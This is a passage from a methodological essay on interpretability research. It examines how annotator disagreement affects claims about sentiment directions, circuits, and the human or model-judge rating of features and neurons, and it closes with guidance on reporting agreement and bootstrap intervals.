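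Tigges and colleagues next checked the direction on ordinary web text. They sampled tokens from across its range and had GPT-4 label each one positive, neutral or negative in context. At the extremes, the direction's sign matched GPT-4's label 78% to 89% of the time, depending on the method. They report doing "only a cursory human sanity check". Without labels from several people, we can't tell how many mismatches came from errors in the direction's sign, errors by GPT-4 or tokens that people would dispute.

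A test with negation gives some evidence that the direction is specific. "Doubt" is a negative word, but "Don't doubt it" is encouraging. In 27 examples like this, the activation at the negated word usually switched between the negative and positive sides of the direction between GPT-2 small's first and tenth layers (in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on the method). So in later layers, the direction reflects more than whether a word is pleasant on its own.

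#### The treebank tests

The main test of dependence on real text used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, whose film-review phrases have labels averaged from three people's ratings. It had four steps:

1. Reduce the labels to positive and negative, and keep only the phrases that Pythia-1.4B classified correctly. This removed 17%.
2. Match phrases of equal length in tokens to make 460 pairs with opposite labels.
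3. In one layer, replace one phrase's value along the direction with the other phrase's value, and leave the rest of the activation alone. This is called directional patching.
4. Count how often the model's preference between the answers "Positive" and "Negative" flips.

The table gives the result for each method's best layer.

| How the researchers found the direction | Flips on template reviews | Flips on treebank pairs |
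|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 100% | 53.5% |
| Difference between averages | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Linear probe | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| K-means | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| PCA | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Random direction | 0% | 0.6% |

Distributed alignment search adjusts a direction until patching along it changes the answer as much as possible. The search's high score is therefore good evidence that the direction can influence the output, but weaker evidence that the model normally relies on it. Lin and Liu (2026) describe later work by Makelov and colleagues that illustrates this problem. Patching the seemingly correct direction had the expected effect, but so did activating a direction at right angles to it. Tigges and colleagues acknowledged that the search might overfit, and included simpler methods as a check. The simpler methods flipped 12% to 17% of the treebank pairs, far more than a random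 direction did but still a small minority.

In a second experiment, the researchers removed the direction from Pythia-2.8B at every token and layer. They used treebank reviews that contained a comma and that the model had classified correctly. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%, while removing random directions changed it by less than 1%. Since guessing would give 50%, the model lost 76% of its accuracy above chance. Removing the direction only at commas, which have no sentiment of their own, lowered accuracy by 18 points, nearly half of the full effect.

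Both experiments left out the phrases that the model got wrong. This makes sense in the patching test, because a swap can't be expected to flip an answer if the model gives both phrases the same one. But it means that the human label matched the model's answer for every phrase tested. The omitted phrases probably included mild or disputed phrases as well as plain mistakes by the model. Only the omitted phrases could have shown whether the direction follows the annotators' judgement or the model's.

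At most, the results show that changing activations in the tested Pythia models along a direction learned from plainly positive and negative words often changes whether the model calls a film-review phrase positive or negative. This applies only to phrases the model already classified as the treebank does. The results establish presence and dependence, and they give some evidence of generality because the direction was learned from templates and worked on real reviews. It remains unclear whether the direction tracks approval or something related, such as a happy mood. Tigges and colleagues raised the possibility that the direction isn't universal but is only the largest part shared by several task-specific directions.

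### Later work on sentiment and emotion

Some later work adds evidence that other models also represent sentiment. For example, *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* (Di Palma, De Bellis et al., 2025) uses probes to find which layers of LLaMA models carry the most information about sentiment. Attempts to separate sentiment from related concepts are more useful for studying a disputed concept.

Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, tried to separate sentiment from tone and audience. They had GPT-4o write about 221 events, such as a restaurant moving a reservation, each with a good and a bad outcome. It wrote every version in four tones and for four kinds of reader. The researchers then subtracted the activations for the bad outcome from those for the good one.

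When averaged over many events, these differences pointed in nearly the same direction, with median cosines of 0.953 to 0.975 in three models. For individual pairs, though, this shared direction typically accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of the difference. The results differ because averaging cancels out what is peculiar to each pair. Part of the remainder varied systematically with tone and audience, so a researcher who looks only at averages will overestimate how much of the model's response to sentiment lies along a single direction.

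Du and colleagues also steered Llama towards a different tone, after removing any part of the tone direction that overlapped with the sentiment direction. GPT-4o chose the steered text as the better match for the target tone in 92.8% of comparisons, and judged that 150 of 152 outputs kept the requested good or bad outcome. This shows that tone can change while sentiment stays the same. To establish that the sentiment direction is specific, they would also need to show that steering along it leaves tone unchanged. The labels came from the writing instructions, and one person checked 80 items, so the study can't show whether people would agree on the labels.

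#### Removing emotion from a sentiment classifier

Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, tested a more closely related concept. They derived directions for eight emotions, including joy and anger, from GoEmotions comments with a single emotion label, then removed the space spanned by those directions from two small Qwen models that were classifying tweets as positive or negative. Accuracy fell by 9.3 and 9.7 points, compared with 0.8 and 0.5 when they removed random spaces of the same dimension.

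The comparison was unfair, because removing the emotion space changed the activations about 6 times as much as removing a random space in the smaller model, and 23 times as much in the larger one. When Khan and colleagues removed only enough of the emotion space to match the size of the random change, performance fell 2.4 and 1.1 points more than it did after the random removal. These differences are better evidence that the content of the change matters as well as its size, though they don't measure the model's full reliance on the directions, since much of the emotion signal remained. On sentences from the treebank, the extra losses were 0.7 and 0.6 points, and neither was significant after correction for multiple tests.

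Even the result on tweets doesn't show that the models use emotion to judge sentiment. The emotion space contained 41% to 67% of the squared length of a direction fitted to sentiment labels, so removing the space also removed much of that direction. Khan and colleagues therefore conclude that their results do not establish "a uniquely emotional mechanism".

#### Emotion concepts in a larger model

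In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) derived directions for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5, using 1,200 stories per emotion that the model wrote itself. The directions therefore reflect the model's idea of each emotion. The researchers checked ten stories for each of 30 emotions, or about one story in 700, which is too few to show how far people would share that idea.

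Sofroniew and colleagues have good evidence that the model's preferences depend on its emotion representations. They asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and turned the choices into Elo scores, which rise when an activity wins more comparisons. Steering with the "blissful" direction while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. To test specificity, they changed only a number in the prompt, such as the dose of a painkiller someone had taken. The emotion activations shifted with the dose, so they were not just responding to emotional words. However, a representation of danger or medical urgency, rather than fear, could also produce this shift.

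Similar doubts apply to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025), which studies how models infer emotions from situations. Changing the model's appraisals, such as whether someone was in control of events, altered the emotion it named, but the study leaves open whether appraisals cause the emotions or merely accompany them. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) reports that emotion probes transferred well between synthetic and real text, and that steering also worked in Hindi, though less well. This transfer is evidence only about the kinds of items in the new datasets. A probe could transfer perfectly between clear cases in two languages and still give no settled answer on disputed cases in either.

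### A circuit whose labels are fixed

Researchers can avoid the need for annotators by choosing a task in which a rule fixes the answer. In indirect object identification, for example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) generated such sentences from 15 templates, filled with random names, places and objects. The right answer is always the name that appears only once. GPT-2 small assigned it a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences.

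Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads, which are components that move information between tokens. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice. Others use that signal to steer later heads away from "John", and the later heads copy the remaining name to the output. To test the circuit, they replaced the activations of all other heads with averages from similar sentences that contained three different names. The circuit could still do most of the task, although it failed their most demanding tests.

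Fixed labels make specificity much easier to test. A researcher can reverse the order of the names and know the right answer without asking anyone. But a task's name can still describe a broader ability than its labels test. In "Mary and John went to the store. Mary was thirsty, so John gave a drink to", both names appear twice, so a rule that discards repeated names has nothing left to output, while most readers would still say "Mary". The templates support the claim that a model finds the unrepeated name, but not that it identifies a grammatical role.

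#### What the fixed labels cost

Being certain of the labels requires restricting the inputs to a narrow range. In each sentence used in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), one person gives another a ring, a kiss, a bone, a basketball, a computer, a necklace, a drink or a snack. Even within this range, the mechanism varies. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt that GPT-2 small answered correctly, and the circuits fell cleanly into two groups according to the order of the names.

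The success rate also depends on what counts as an answer. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for GPT-2 small, rather than 99.3%. The 99.3% figure comes from comparing only the two names, and the model gave the right name an average probability of just 49%. If any other word counted as a failure in the 79.7% figure, that would explain the gap.

A circuit can also match a model's successes without explaining its mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) compared the choices of the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found with those of the full model. The circuit made the same choice as the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those the model got wrong. Other circuits, found by automated methods, reproduced 11.4% to 41.7% of the model's errors in the same setting.

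An overall average would hide this. In one of their test sets, the model was wrong on 225 of 26,000 prompts, or 0.9%. At that rate, a circuit with the scores above would agree with the model on about 98.8% of prompts. Zhang and colleagues then searched for missing components. Adding 63 combinations of head and position raised the share of errors reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1% on new prompts, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 points. The original circuit had therefore omitted computations that affect the model's behavior. The treebank tests of the sentiment direction could not have revealed a similar gap, because they included no model errors.

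### Does causal evidence make disagreement irrelevant?

Someone might argue that annotators don't matter once a researcher has causal evidence. If changing the activations changes the output, that effect is a fact about the network, however people label the inputs.

Swapping activations can show that a model's answer depends on a direction, but it doesn't justify calling that direction "sentiment". Suppose a researcher swaps activations between approving, cheerful phrases and phrases that are neither. If the answer flips, the researcher still can't tell whether the direction tracks approval or mood, just as items that annotators agree on can't show which definition a probe follows. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about sentiment and topic, which a researcher can't separate unless one varies while the other stays the same.

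A defender could define sentiment as whatever makes the model answer "Positive". Disagreement between annotators is then irrelevant, and the claim may be enough for someone who wants to control the model's answers. But the claim is now only about when the model produces a particular word. Finding out whether the model uses that word as people do still requires people's labels.

Disagreement can also change the causal result. This example uses a kappa of 0.60 and the same assumptions as the earlier score ceilings, that label errors are independent and the two labels are equally common. If a researcher pairs phrases labelled positive with phrases labelled negative, each pair has an 80% chance of being a real contrast, with both labels right or both wrong. Even a perfect swap would therefore flip only 80% of the answers, or about 93% with labels from a majority of three annotators. Keeping only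 phrases that the model classifies correctly avoids this problem, but it also removes the cases where the model and the annotators disagree, which could distinguish the model's judgement from theirs.

Causal evidence would not be decisive even if the labels were perfect. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe two teams that studied the same model on the same algorithmic task and proposed contradictory mechanisms. Lin and Liu argue that researchers should state the assumptions behind a causal claim, for example that patching doesn't activate a pathway that is normally dormant. They report that none of 30 interpretability papers had a section on such assumptions. That count is weak evidence because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, although a search of the main text of ten papers also found none. Agreement between the coders on whether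 a paper disclosed its assumptions was also low, with a kappa of 0.26.

### Can a mechanism compute a disputed concept?

The opposite argument is that no amount of causal evidence could be enough. To compute X, a mechanism has to return the right value of X for each input. If people can reasonably disagree about whether "a devastating account of a childhood in war" is positive, there is no right value to return for that input, so no mechanism can compute sentiment.

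The natural reply is that vague concepts have clear cases. No exact height separates tall people from everyone else, but someone two metres tall is tall. Similarly, a mechanism that reliably separates clear praise from clear complaint has a property worth naming, even if some phrases have no right answer. The original argument also assumes that a mechanism must output yes or no, but it could output a graded value, with disputed phrases in the middle.

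This reply supports a limited claim, but success on clear cases doesn't show which rule the mechanism follows in other cases. Joshi and colleagues connect this problem to work by the philosophers W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson on interpreting an unfamiliar language. Judging from a speaker's behaviour alone, a word that seems to mean "cold" might refer to temperature or to discomfort, and several meanings can fit everything observed so far.

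Testing more items, especially disputed ones, can show which rule a mechanism follows, but no experiment on a network can show where the boundary of "positive" ought to lie. Researchers can borrow a practical standard from supervaluationism, one philosophical account of vagueness, which counts a statement as true if it holds on every reasonable way of drawing the boundary. The claim "This direction separates plain praise from plain complaint" could meet that standard. "This direction classifies war films correctly" probably couldn't, so a researcher would have to say which definition of "positive" makes it true.

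The reply is weakest for concepts, such as strategic deception, that have no agreed set of clear cases. For these, researchers can more safely claim that a mechanism affects something narrower, such as whether the model contradicts facts in its prompt.

### Swapping activations between disputed items

An intervention can test specificity directly if it uses items on which rival definitions give opposite labels. For example, positive sentiment could be defined as the reviewer recommending the film or as the phrase describing a happy mood.

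| Phrase | Recommends the film | Happy mood |
|---|---|---|
| A joyful film I'd gladly see again | Yes | Yes |
| A dreary film I regret seeing | No | No |
| A devastating account of a childhood in war | Yes | No |
| Relentlessly cheerful, even at the funeral | No | Yes |

Annotators label each phrase under both definitions, and separately say whether they would call it positive. The researcher keeps the phrases on which they split over "positive" but largely agree about the recommendation and the mood. The experiment then goes as follows:

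1. Fit the direction d, scaled to length 1, on agreed phrases only, and fix the layer and token position.
2. Record the model's unmodified answer to every phrase as m, its score for "Positive" minus its score for "Negative".
3. Choose a source phrase and a recipient phrase, with activations hₛ and hᵣ. Replace the recipient's value along d with the source's by setting h′ = hᵣ + [(hₛ − hᵣ)·d]d.
4. Measure the change in m. Do this for agreed pairs and for disputed pairs, in both directions.
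5. Repeat with random directions, making the change to the activations equally large.

If the war phrase is the source and the funeral phrase the recipient, a direction that tracks recommendation should push the answer towards "Positive", while one that tracks mood should push it towards "Negative".

| Agreed pairs | Disputed pairs | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| The answer moves towards the source's label | It moves towards the source's recommendation | On these phrases, the dependence follows recommendation and not mood |
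| The same | It moves towards the source's mood | The direction carries mood, so "sentiment" is a misleading name for it |
| The same | It hardly moves | The direction barely separates the disputed phrases, and the claim should cover clear cases only |
| The same | It moves a lot, but in line with neither definition | Some other property, such as topic, affects the direction |
| No more change than with random directions | Any result | The direction has no demonstrated effect here, so the test can't show what it tracks |

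If the model answers according to recommendation without the swap, but the swap pushes it towards the source's mood, the model must be using other information to reach its usual answer. If the swap has no effect on disputed pairs, the researcher can replace the whole activation. If that produces an effect that follows recommendation, the model does distinguish the phrases at that point, but not along d.

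The layer also matters, because close to the output a direction may just carry the answer the model has already chosen. Swapping it would then transfer that answer, whatever the direction represented in earlier layers. Running the test at several layers on the tokens of the phrase itself, before the model reaches the question, reduces this risk.

Researchers can also measure where a disputed phrase falls between the clear cases. They insert values from clearly negative, clearly positive and disputed sources into the same recipients, and calculate

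r = (m_disputed − m_negative) / (m_positive − m_negative)

where each m is the average after the swap. If the averages are −4 for negative sources, 4 for positive ones and 2 for a disputed phrase, r is 6/8, or 0.75, and the phrase acts more like praise than complaint. The values should be calculated phrase by phrase, since an average of 0.5 could come from phrases that all fall in the middle or from an even mixture of zeros and ones.

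Reusing phrases can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Pairing 20 source phrases with 20 recipient phrases gives 400 swaps from only 40 phrases, and one odd phrase affects 20 swaps. Confidence intervals should therefore come from resampling phrases rather than swaps. The result also applies only to the definitions tested. If every recommended film in the set were a drama and every film not recommended were a comedy, a direction that tracked genre would produce the same pattern as one that tracked recommendation.

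## When people label the features themselves

The human labels discussed so far describe inputs, such as prompts and reviews. Researchers who start by decomposing a network into features need people to judge what each feature means, or whether it means anything. Annotators may see different patterns in the same examples of a feature, or they may agree that it stands for "praise" but disagree about which new texts contain praise.

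### What raters see and decide

A rater usually reads short passages on which the feature was active, with the activating tokens highlighted. The choice of passages affects the label. Suppose a feature is most active on "furious" and "livid" but also weakly active on "overjoyed" and "heartbroken". A rater who sees only the strongest examples will label it "anger", when "strong emotion" would be more accurate. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by sorting each feature's examples into four groups by activation strength and sampling five from each.

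Studies also ask raters for different kinds of judgement:

- Does the feature have a recognisable meaning?
- Does an explanation, usually written by a language model, fit the examples?
- Given an explanation, on which new passages will the feature be active?
- Which inputs contain the named concept? Here raters don't see the activations, and the researcher compares their answers with the activations afterwards.

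Researchers can check the last two kinds of answer against the network by measuring whether the feature was active. For the first two, they have little evidence except whether other raters agree.

### Whether two people rated the same feature

Measuring agreement requires at least two people to judge the same feature, but in some studies each feature has only one rater. In one design for comparing two kinds of sparse autoencoder, each rater judges a different set of features, half from each autoencoder, without knowing which autoencoder a feature came from. The comparison is fair, since a strict rater marks down both autoencoders. But if raters call 70% of the features interpretable, they may be applying a shared standard, or they may be saying "yes" at random 70% of the time. Random answers would also make the two autoencoders look equally good even if one were much better, so a finding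 of no clear difference is hard to interpret.

A shared set of features solves this with modest extra work. If five raters have 30 features each, adding the same 20 features to everyone's list raises the total from 150 ratings to 250.

### Three experts and five diagnoses

DECODE is a tool for finding out why an explanation of a feature fails. Three interpretability researchers used it to sort 16,384 features from Gemma-2-9B into five categories. A feature could be well explained, or it could be noisy, with no coherent pattern in its examples. Its explanation could miss a surface pattern, such as a shared prefix, or a contextual one, such as topic. In the fifth category, two features split one concept arbitrarily. For example, one feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature.

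Cohen's kappa between pairs of experts ranged from 0.48 to 0.66, but these figures are based on very few features. Of the 233 features that the experts gave final labels by hand, 200 had a label from only one expert. The published totals imply that the three pairs had 16, 18 and 25 features in common. If two people agree on 18 of 25 features and chance agreement is 44%, kappa is 0.50, with a 95% interval of about 0.19 to 0.81. The differences between the pairs could easily be due to chance.

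Kim and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to differences in strictness, meaning that some experts were more willing than others to call a feature well explained instead of noisy. If each expert's strictness were stable, the strictest expert should use "well explained" least throughout. But one expert gave this label to 58% of the features they labelled by hand, the highest share of the three, and had the lowest share (45%) after a classifier extended each expert's labels to the whole set. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the experts mostly inspected different features and the classifier made mistakes.

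The disagreement has two other plausible causes. The tool deliberately directs experts to features its classifier finds uncertain, which probably makes agreement lower than it would be on a random sample. The experts also worked in different orders. Two studied the examples before reading the explanations, while the third read the explanations first and later reversed three labels. For one feature, that expert rejected the suggested meaning "missing" after finding few matches, then noticed on a second look that the examples expressed the idea in other words, such as "citation omitted". Showing everyone the examples first would remove this source of disagreement.

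Automatic labelling can turn small differences between annotators into large ones. One expert labelled three features by hand as having a missed surface pattern, and another labelled four. The classifier's final totals for that category were 70 for the first expert and 820 for the second.

### Two levels of agreement on the same features

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, describe features by what activates them and by what they make the model more likely to write. For example, a feature might be active on "cat" and "kitten" and promote "cute" and "lovely". Their system proposes a link between the two, in this case from cats to affectionate words. Two researchers, working independently and without seeing the system's scores, rated the plausibility of the link for 40 features from 1 to 5. They also classed each link as "equivalent" (the same concept on both sides),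 "shift" (different concepts with an understandable connection) or "break" (no coherent connection).

Annotators agreed more about plausibility (weighted kappa 0.84) than about the type of link (ordinary kappa 0.58). The partial credit that weighted kappa gives for near misses probably explains little of the gap, because kappa was still 0.83 when Liu and colleagues reduced plausibility to pass or fail, which allows no partial credit.

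The choice of features is a more likely explanation. The sample deliberately included features with low, middle and high scores, and people agree more easily when some links are plainly good and others plainly bad. Agreement on plausibility would probably be lower among features that all scored well.

The definitions may also have caused disagreement. The two researchers chose the same type of link for 28 of the 40 features, so a kappa of 0.576 implies chance agreement of about 29%. With three labels, chance agreement is at least a third if both people use each label at the same rate as each other. The researchers must therefore have used the labels at different rates, as they would if one of them required a closer match before calling two concepts equivalent. To test this, researchers could use examples to clarify when concepts count as equivalent, then have the same people label new features.

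### When nearly every rating is high

A narrow range of ratings makes agreement hard to measure. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) collected 612 ratings from 15 people, who judged answers that a language model had written about network components. With scores above 4 out of 5, it is hard to tell whether the raters could distinguish good answers from poor ones. Even perfect agreement about the answers wouldn't show that the components themselves were interpretable.

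Alpha depends strongly on the range of the ratings. In an invented example, two raters score 100 explanations, and each gives half of them 4 and half of them 5, with no relation between their choices. The two ratings of each explanation differ by at most one point, but alpha is about 0. Adding 25 nonsensical explanations that both raters score as 1 raises alpha for numerical ratings to 0.91, although the raters are no better at distinguishing the first 100.

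Researchers sometimes attribute a low alpha to the narrow range of ratings. *Computational Phenomenology of Borderline Personality Disorder* (2025), a study from outside interpretability, reports an alpha of 0.55 for human ratings and attributes the low value to coders varying between 4 and 5. That can't fully explain it, because only about 86% of the ratings were within one point of each other. The lowest rating was 3 and the highest was 5, so in the other 14% of cases one coder must have given a 3 and another a 5.

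A better test is to mix in explanations of other features. If raters score these much lower than the real ones, they can at least recognise a wrong explanation. The researcher should still calculate agreement on the real explanations separately, because the planted ones will raise overall agreement, as they did in the example.

### Rater errors and rare concepts

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, study neurons in two image classifiers. They object to asking people only whether an explanation fits the images that activate a neuron most. If a neuron responds only to poodles, those images all fit the explanation "dog", and the rater never sees the other dogs that don't activate it. They therefore measure the correlation, over all images, between the neuron's activation and whether the named concept is present.

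Correlation is a stricter test, but rater errors can make it unreliable when a concept is rare. Crowd workers gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time. Suppose a concept is present in 1% of 10,000 images, and a neuron is active on exactly those 100. With one rating per image and a 13% error rate, raters would correctly mark 87 of the 100 images but also wrongly mark 1,287 of the other 9,900. Only 6% of the marked images would contain the concept.

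If p is the share of images with the concept, e the error rate and q = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e the share that raters mark, the perfect neuron's expected correlation with single ratings is

(1 − 2e) × √(p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q)))

Suppose 1% of images contain a concept, and annotators mislabel 13% of images whether or not the concept is present. A feature that is active exactly when the concept is present would then have a correlation of only 0.21 with the annotators' labels. If half the images contained the concept, the correlation would be 0.74. A researcher who didn't allow for the concept's rarity might therefore reject a perfect explanation of the feature.

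| Ratings of 10,000 images, 100 with the concept | Correctly marked | Wrongly marked | Correlation for a perfect neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rating, 13% errors | 87 | 1,287 | 0.21 |
| Majority of three, 13% errors each | 95 | 458 | 0.39 |
| One rating, 13% of real examples missed, 1% false alarms | 87 | 99 | 0.63 |

The last row matters because the 13% figure may not apply equally to every image. For example, few people would see a lizard in a photograph of a bus. Oikarinen and colleagues measured the rate on five neurons with clear concepts such as "lizard", by comparing workers' answers with the labels in ImageNet, a large image dataset. Some apparent errors may be gaps in those labels, such as a lizard in an image labelled as something else. Workers would probably disagree with any single reference label more often when the concept is one that people dispute.

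#### Choosing which images to rate

Rating all 50,000 images for one explanation would cost about $600 with three workers per image. A small random sample is cheaper but may contain no examples of a rare concept. Importance sampling avoids this by showing raters the most informative images more often and then correcting for it:

1. Use SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a phrase, to estimate whether each image contains the concept.
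2. Multiply this estimate by the neuron's activation, after measuring both relative to their averages. Choose images with probability roughly proportional to the size of the product.
3. Have people rate the chosen images.
4. Weight each image by its probability under ordinary random sampling divided by its probability under the new scheme. An image that was ten times as likely to be chosen counts a tenth as much.

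This method reached similar accuracy with about a thirtieth of the images. Choosing images by activation alone saved less money, but it is useful when no model can estimate the concept.

#### Combining the ratings

A majority vote ignores how rare the concept is. Oikarinen and colleagues instead use Bayes' rule, which starts from the probability that an image contains the concept before anyone has rated it (the prior). With an error rate η,

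odds after rating = prior odds × ((1 − η) / η)^(yes votes − no votes)

At η = 0.13, each extra "yes" multiplies the odds by about 6.7. The table gives the resulting probability that the concept is present.

| Votes | Prior 0.1% | Prior 1% | Prior 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One yes | 0.7% | 6% | 87% |
| Two yes | 4% | 31% | 98% |
| Two yes, one no | 0.7% | 6% | 87% |
| Three yes | 23% | 75% | 99.7% |

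A majority vote would treat "two yes, one no" as a definite yes in every column. Taking each image's prior from SigLIP cut the number of ratings needed by another factor of about five. Together, the two methods reduced the estimated cost of evaluating 1,000 explanations from $108,000 to $720, with two workers rating each of 90 images per explanation. In the test on five neurons, the estimated correlations at this budget were off by about 12% on average.

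The savings make the result depend more on SigLIP. If SigLIP puts the probability that a concept is present at 0.1%, positive labels from two people raise it only to 4%. The method that came first in the final comparison also used SigLIP to help generate its explanations. Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the analysis with a prior of 1% for every image, and that method still came first for both classifiers. But its lead over the runner-up was only 0.02 to 0.03, not much more than the standard errors of the two scores.

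The Bayesian method, like the basic score ceiling for probes, assumes that each image has a right answer and that raters make random errors. One concept in the study was "ground beetle". If most raters accept any black beetle as one, extra ratings will make the wrong label look more certain. For a disputed concept such as "menacing", the researcher should instead compare the activations with the share of people who said yes.

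### When a model judge's match with people is reassuring

Researchers who use model judges to evaluate explanations usually check only a few of the judgements against people. In *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one model explained a feature from 15 passages, and another, GPT-5-mini, used the explanation to predict which of 15 new passages would activate the feature. The accuracy of these predictions was the feature's interpretability score. Three people then did both steps themselves for 30 features, making 450 predictions each. On average, they agreed with GPT-5-mini on 97.3% of passages, but the correlation between their scores and the model's was only 0.74, ranging from 0.63 to 0.86.

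The match rate compares answers about individual passages and is well above chance. If a person and the model each marked a third of the passages, they would agree by chance on 56% of them, and a match rate of 97.3% would give a kappa of 0.94. If each marked only a tenth, kappa would still be 0.85. The correlation compares scores for whole features. These scores averaged about 0.92 for most of the autoencoders tested, so they probably varied little. One wrong prediction in 15 changes a score by almost 0.07, so a few different answers can lower the correlation substantially.

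The three people also agreed with each other. They worked on the same features, and each matched the model on at least 96.7% of passages, so any two of them must have matched each other on at least 93.4%. They wrote their own explanations before predicting, so they weren't simply following the model's wording.

This is reassuring evidence that the model can stand in for people on features like these, one of which responds to words for round shapes. It is much weaker evidence for ranking similar autoencoders. The new method scored 0.924 and the one it builds on scored 0.921. That difference is about a ninth of the 2.7% mismatch between the model and people. Jin and colleagues conclude only that their method doesn't significantly affect interpretability, which takes less precise measurement to support than a claim that it improves interpretability.

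Liu and colleagues compared their judge with two researchers, and the researchers with each other, on the same 40 features. The judge gave the same pass or fail decision as one researcher on 95% of the features and as the other on 92.5%, while the two researchers agreed on 92.5%. Replacing one researcher with the judge would have made little difference on those features.

The result may not extend to harder cases. When a second model judged the final interpretations of 250 features, it matched the first judge's decisions on the proposed links only 80.4% of the time. If both passed about 80% of features, chance agreement would be 68% and kappa about 0.39. The system also revises each interpretation until it passes, for up to ten rounds. Some may pass because the system has found what the judge accepts, so people should check plenty of the interpretations that pass, especially those that needed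 many rounds.

DECODE provides some evidence that relying on automated scores can lead researchers to accept features that people would reject. A baseline that used only model-calculated scores correctly identified 10% of noisy features and classified 58% of them as well explained. The classifier that extended the three experts' labels correctly identified 67% to 87%. The reference labels aren't an independent standard, because they came from one of the tool's developers, who had read a language model's reasons for its own labels. Still, the gap is large, and the baseline's mistakes would make a set of features look more interpretable than it was.

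A judge can predict a feature's activations perfectly even when people disagree about whether the feature has the right name. Suppose a feature called "threats" is active on "Nice car, it'd be a shame if something happened to it", and the judge predicts this correctly. If half of readers take the sentence as a joke, the name is still open to dispute. To find out how widely people would accept the name, the researcher can ask people who have never seen the feature to mark threats in a mix of active and inactive passages, then check whether the feature is more active on the passages that more of them mark.

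## Reporting a result and its uncertainty

Readers can judge a claim about a probe, circuit or feature only if they know who labelled the data, how often the annotators agreed, and what happened on the items they disagreed on. Researchers often leave some of this out. James cites Klie and colleagues, who reviewed 591 language datasets and found that quality control was uneven and that many kappas were reported without regard to rare labels, sample size or the annotators' expertise.

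### What to put in the results section

A results section that relies on human labels should give:

1. **The source of the labels.** State who the annotators were, how many there were in total and per item, what instructions they followed, and what rule merged their labels.
2. **The dropped items.** Give the number, the rule for dropping them, and whether they came out of the training data, the test data or both.
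3. **Agreement.** Report a statistic chosen in advance, its interval, and agreement on each label.
4. **Scores on agreed and disputed items.** Define "disputed" before looking at the probe's answers.
5. **Scores against each annotator and against the majority.** For comparison, add how often an annotator matches a majority in which they had no vote.
6. **An interval for the probe's score.** State whether it allows for a different choice of items, of annotators, or of both.
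7. **The unmerged labels**, with an anonymous identifier for each annotator.

Exact numbers matter. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), an audit of papers from 2018 to 2025, counts annotators' age, gender or education as reported only if a paper gives actual figures.

In an invented example, five annotators label 400 test prompts as harmful or safe, using each label equally often overall. Fleiss' kappa is 0.58, and resampling the prompts gives an interval of 0.53 to 0.63.

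| How the annotators voted | Prompts | Probe matches the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Five to none | 240 | 231 (96%) |
| Four to one | 60 | 54 (90%) |
| Three to two | 100 | 63 (63%) |
| All prompts | 400 | 348 (87%) |

The 63% may be close to the best possible score, even though it looks like a failure. Suppose that for each of these 100 prompts, 60% of annotators would choose one label and 40% the other. A probe that always predicted the more popular label would match a three-to-two vote only 60% of the time, because the other 40% of those votes would favor the less popular label. The low score therefore doesn't show whether the probe or the vote is unreliable.

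The probe matches annotators A to E on 92%, 88%, 84%, 80% and 66% of prompts, an average of 82%. The majority score doesn't show how much E differs from the others. E may have been careless or may have followed another rule, and relabelling some prompts would help show which.

### An interval that covers the annotators

The usual bootstrap interval resamples items and keeps the annotators fixed. In this example, the interval for the average match runs from about 79.5% to 84.5%. It is the right interval for a claim about these five people, but it is too narrow for a claim about annotators in general, because five other people might not include anyone like E.

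Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, resample both. When every annotator has labelled every item, the procedure is:

1. Draw as many items as the dataset contains, at random and with repeats allowed.
2. Draw as many annotators as there were, again with repeats. Use the same draw for every item.
3. Build a new table from the drawn annotators' labels on the drawn items. Anything drawn twice counts twice.
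4. Recompute the score from this table, including any majority votes.
5. Repeat thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the scores.

A table of four prompts and three annotators is enough to show one round. A 1 means that the probe matches the annotator's label.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prompt 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Prompt 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

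The probe's average match is 9 out of 12, or 75%. Suppose we resample the prompts and draw 1, 3, 3 and 4. With the same annotators, the score is 8 out of 12, or 67%. If we also resample the annotators and draw B, C and C, prompts 1 and 4 still contribute three matches each, but both copies of prompt 3 contribute none, so the score falls to 6 out of 12, or 50%.

For the 400 prompts, two-way resampling gives an interval of about 74% to 90%, more than three times as wide as the usual one. Collecting more prompts would barely narrow the two-way interval. With 4,000 prompts, it would still extend about eight percentage points either side of the estimate, while the usual interval would extend less than one.

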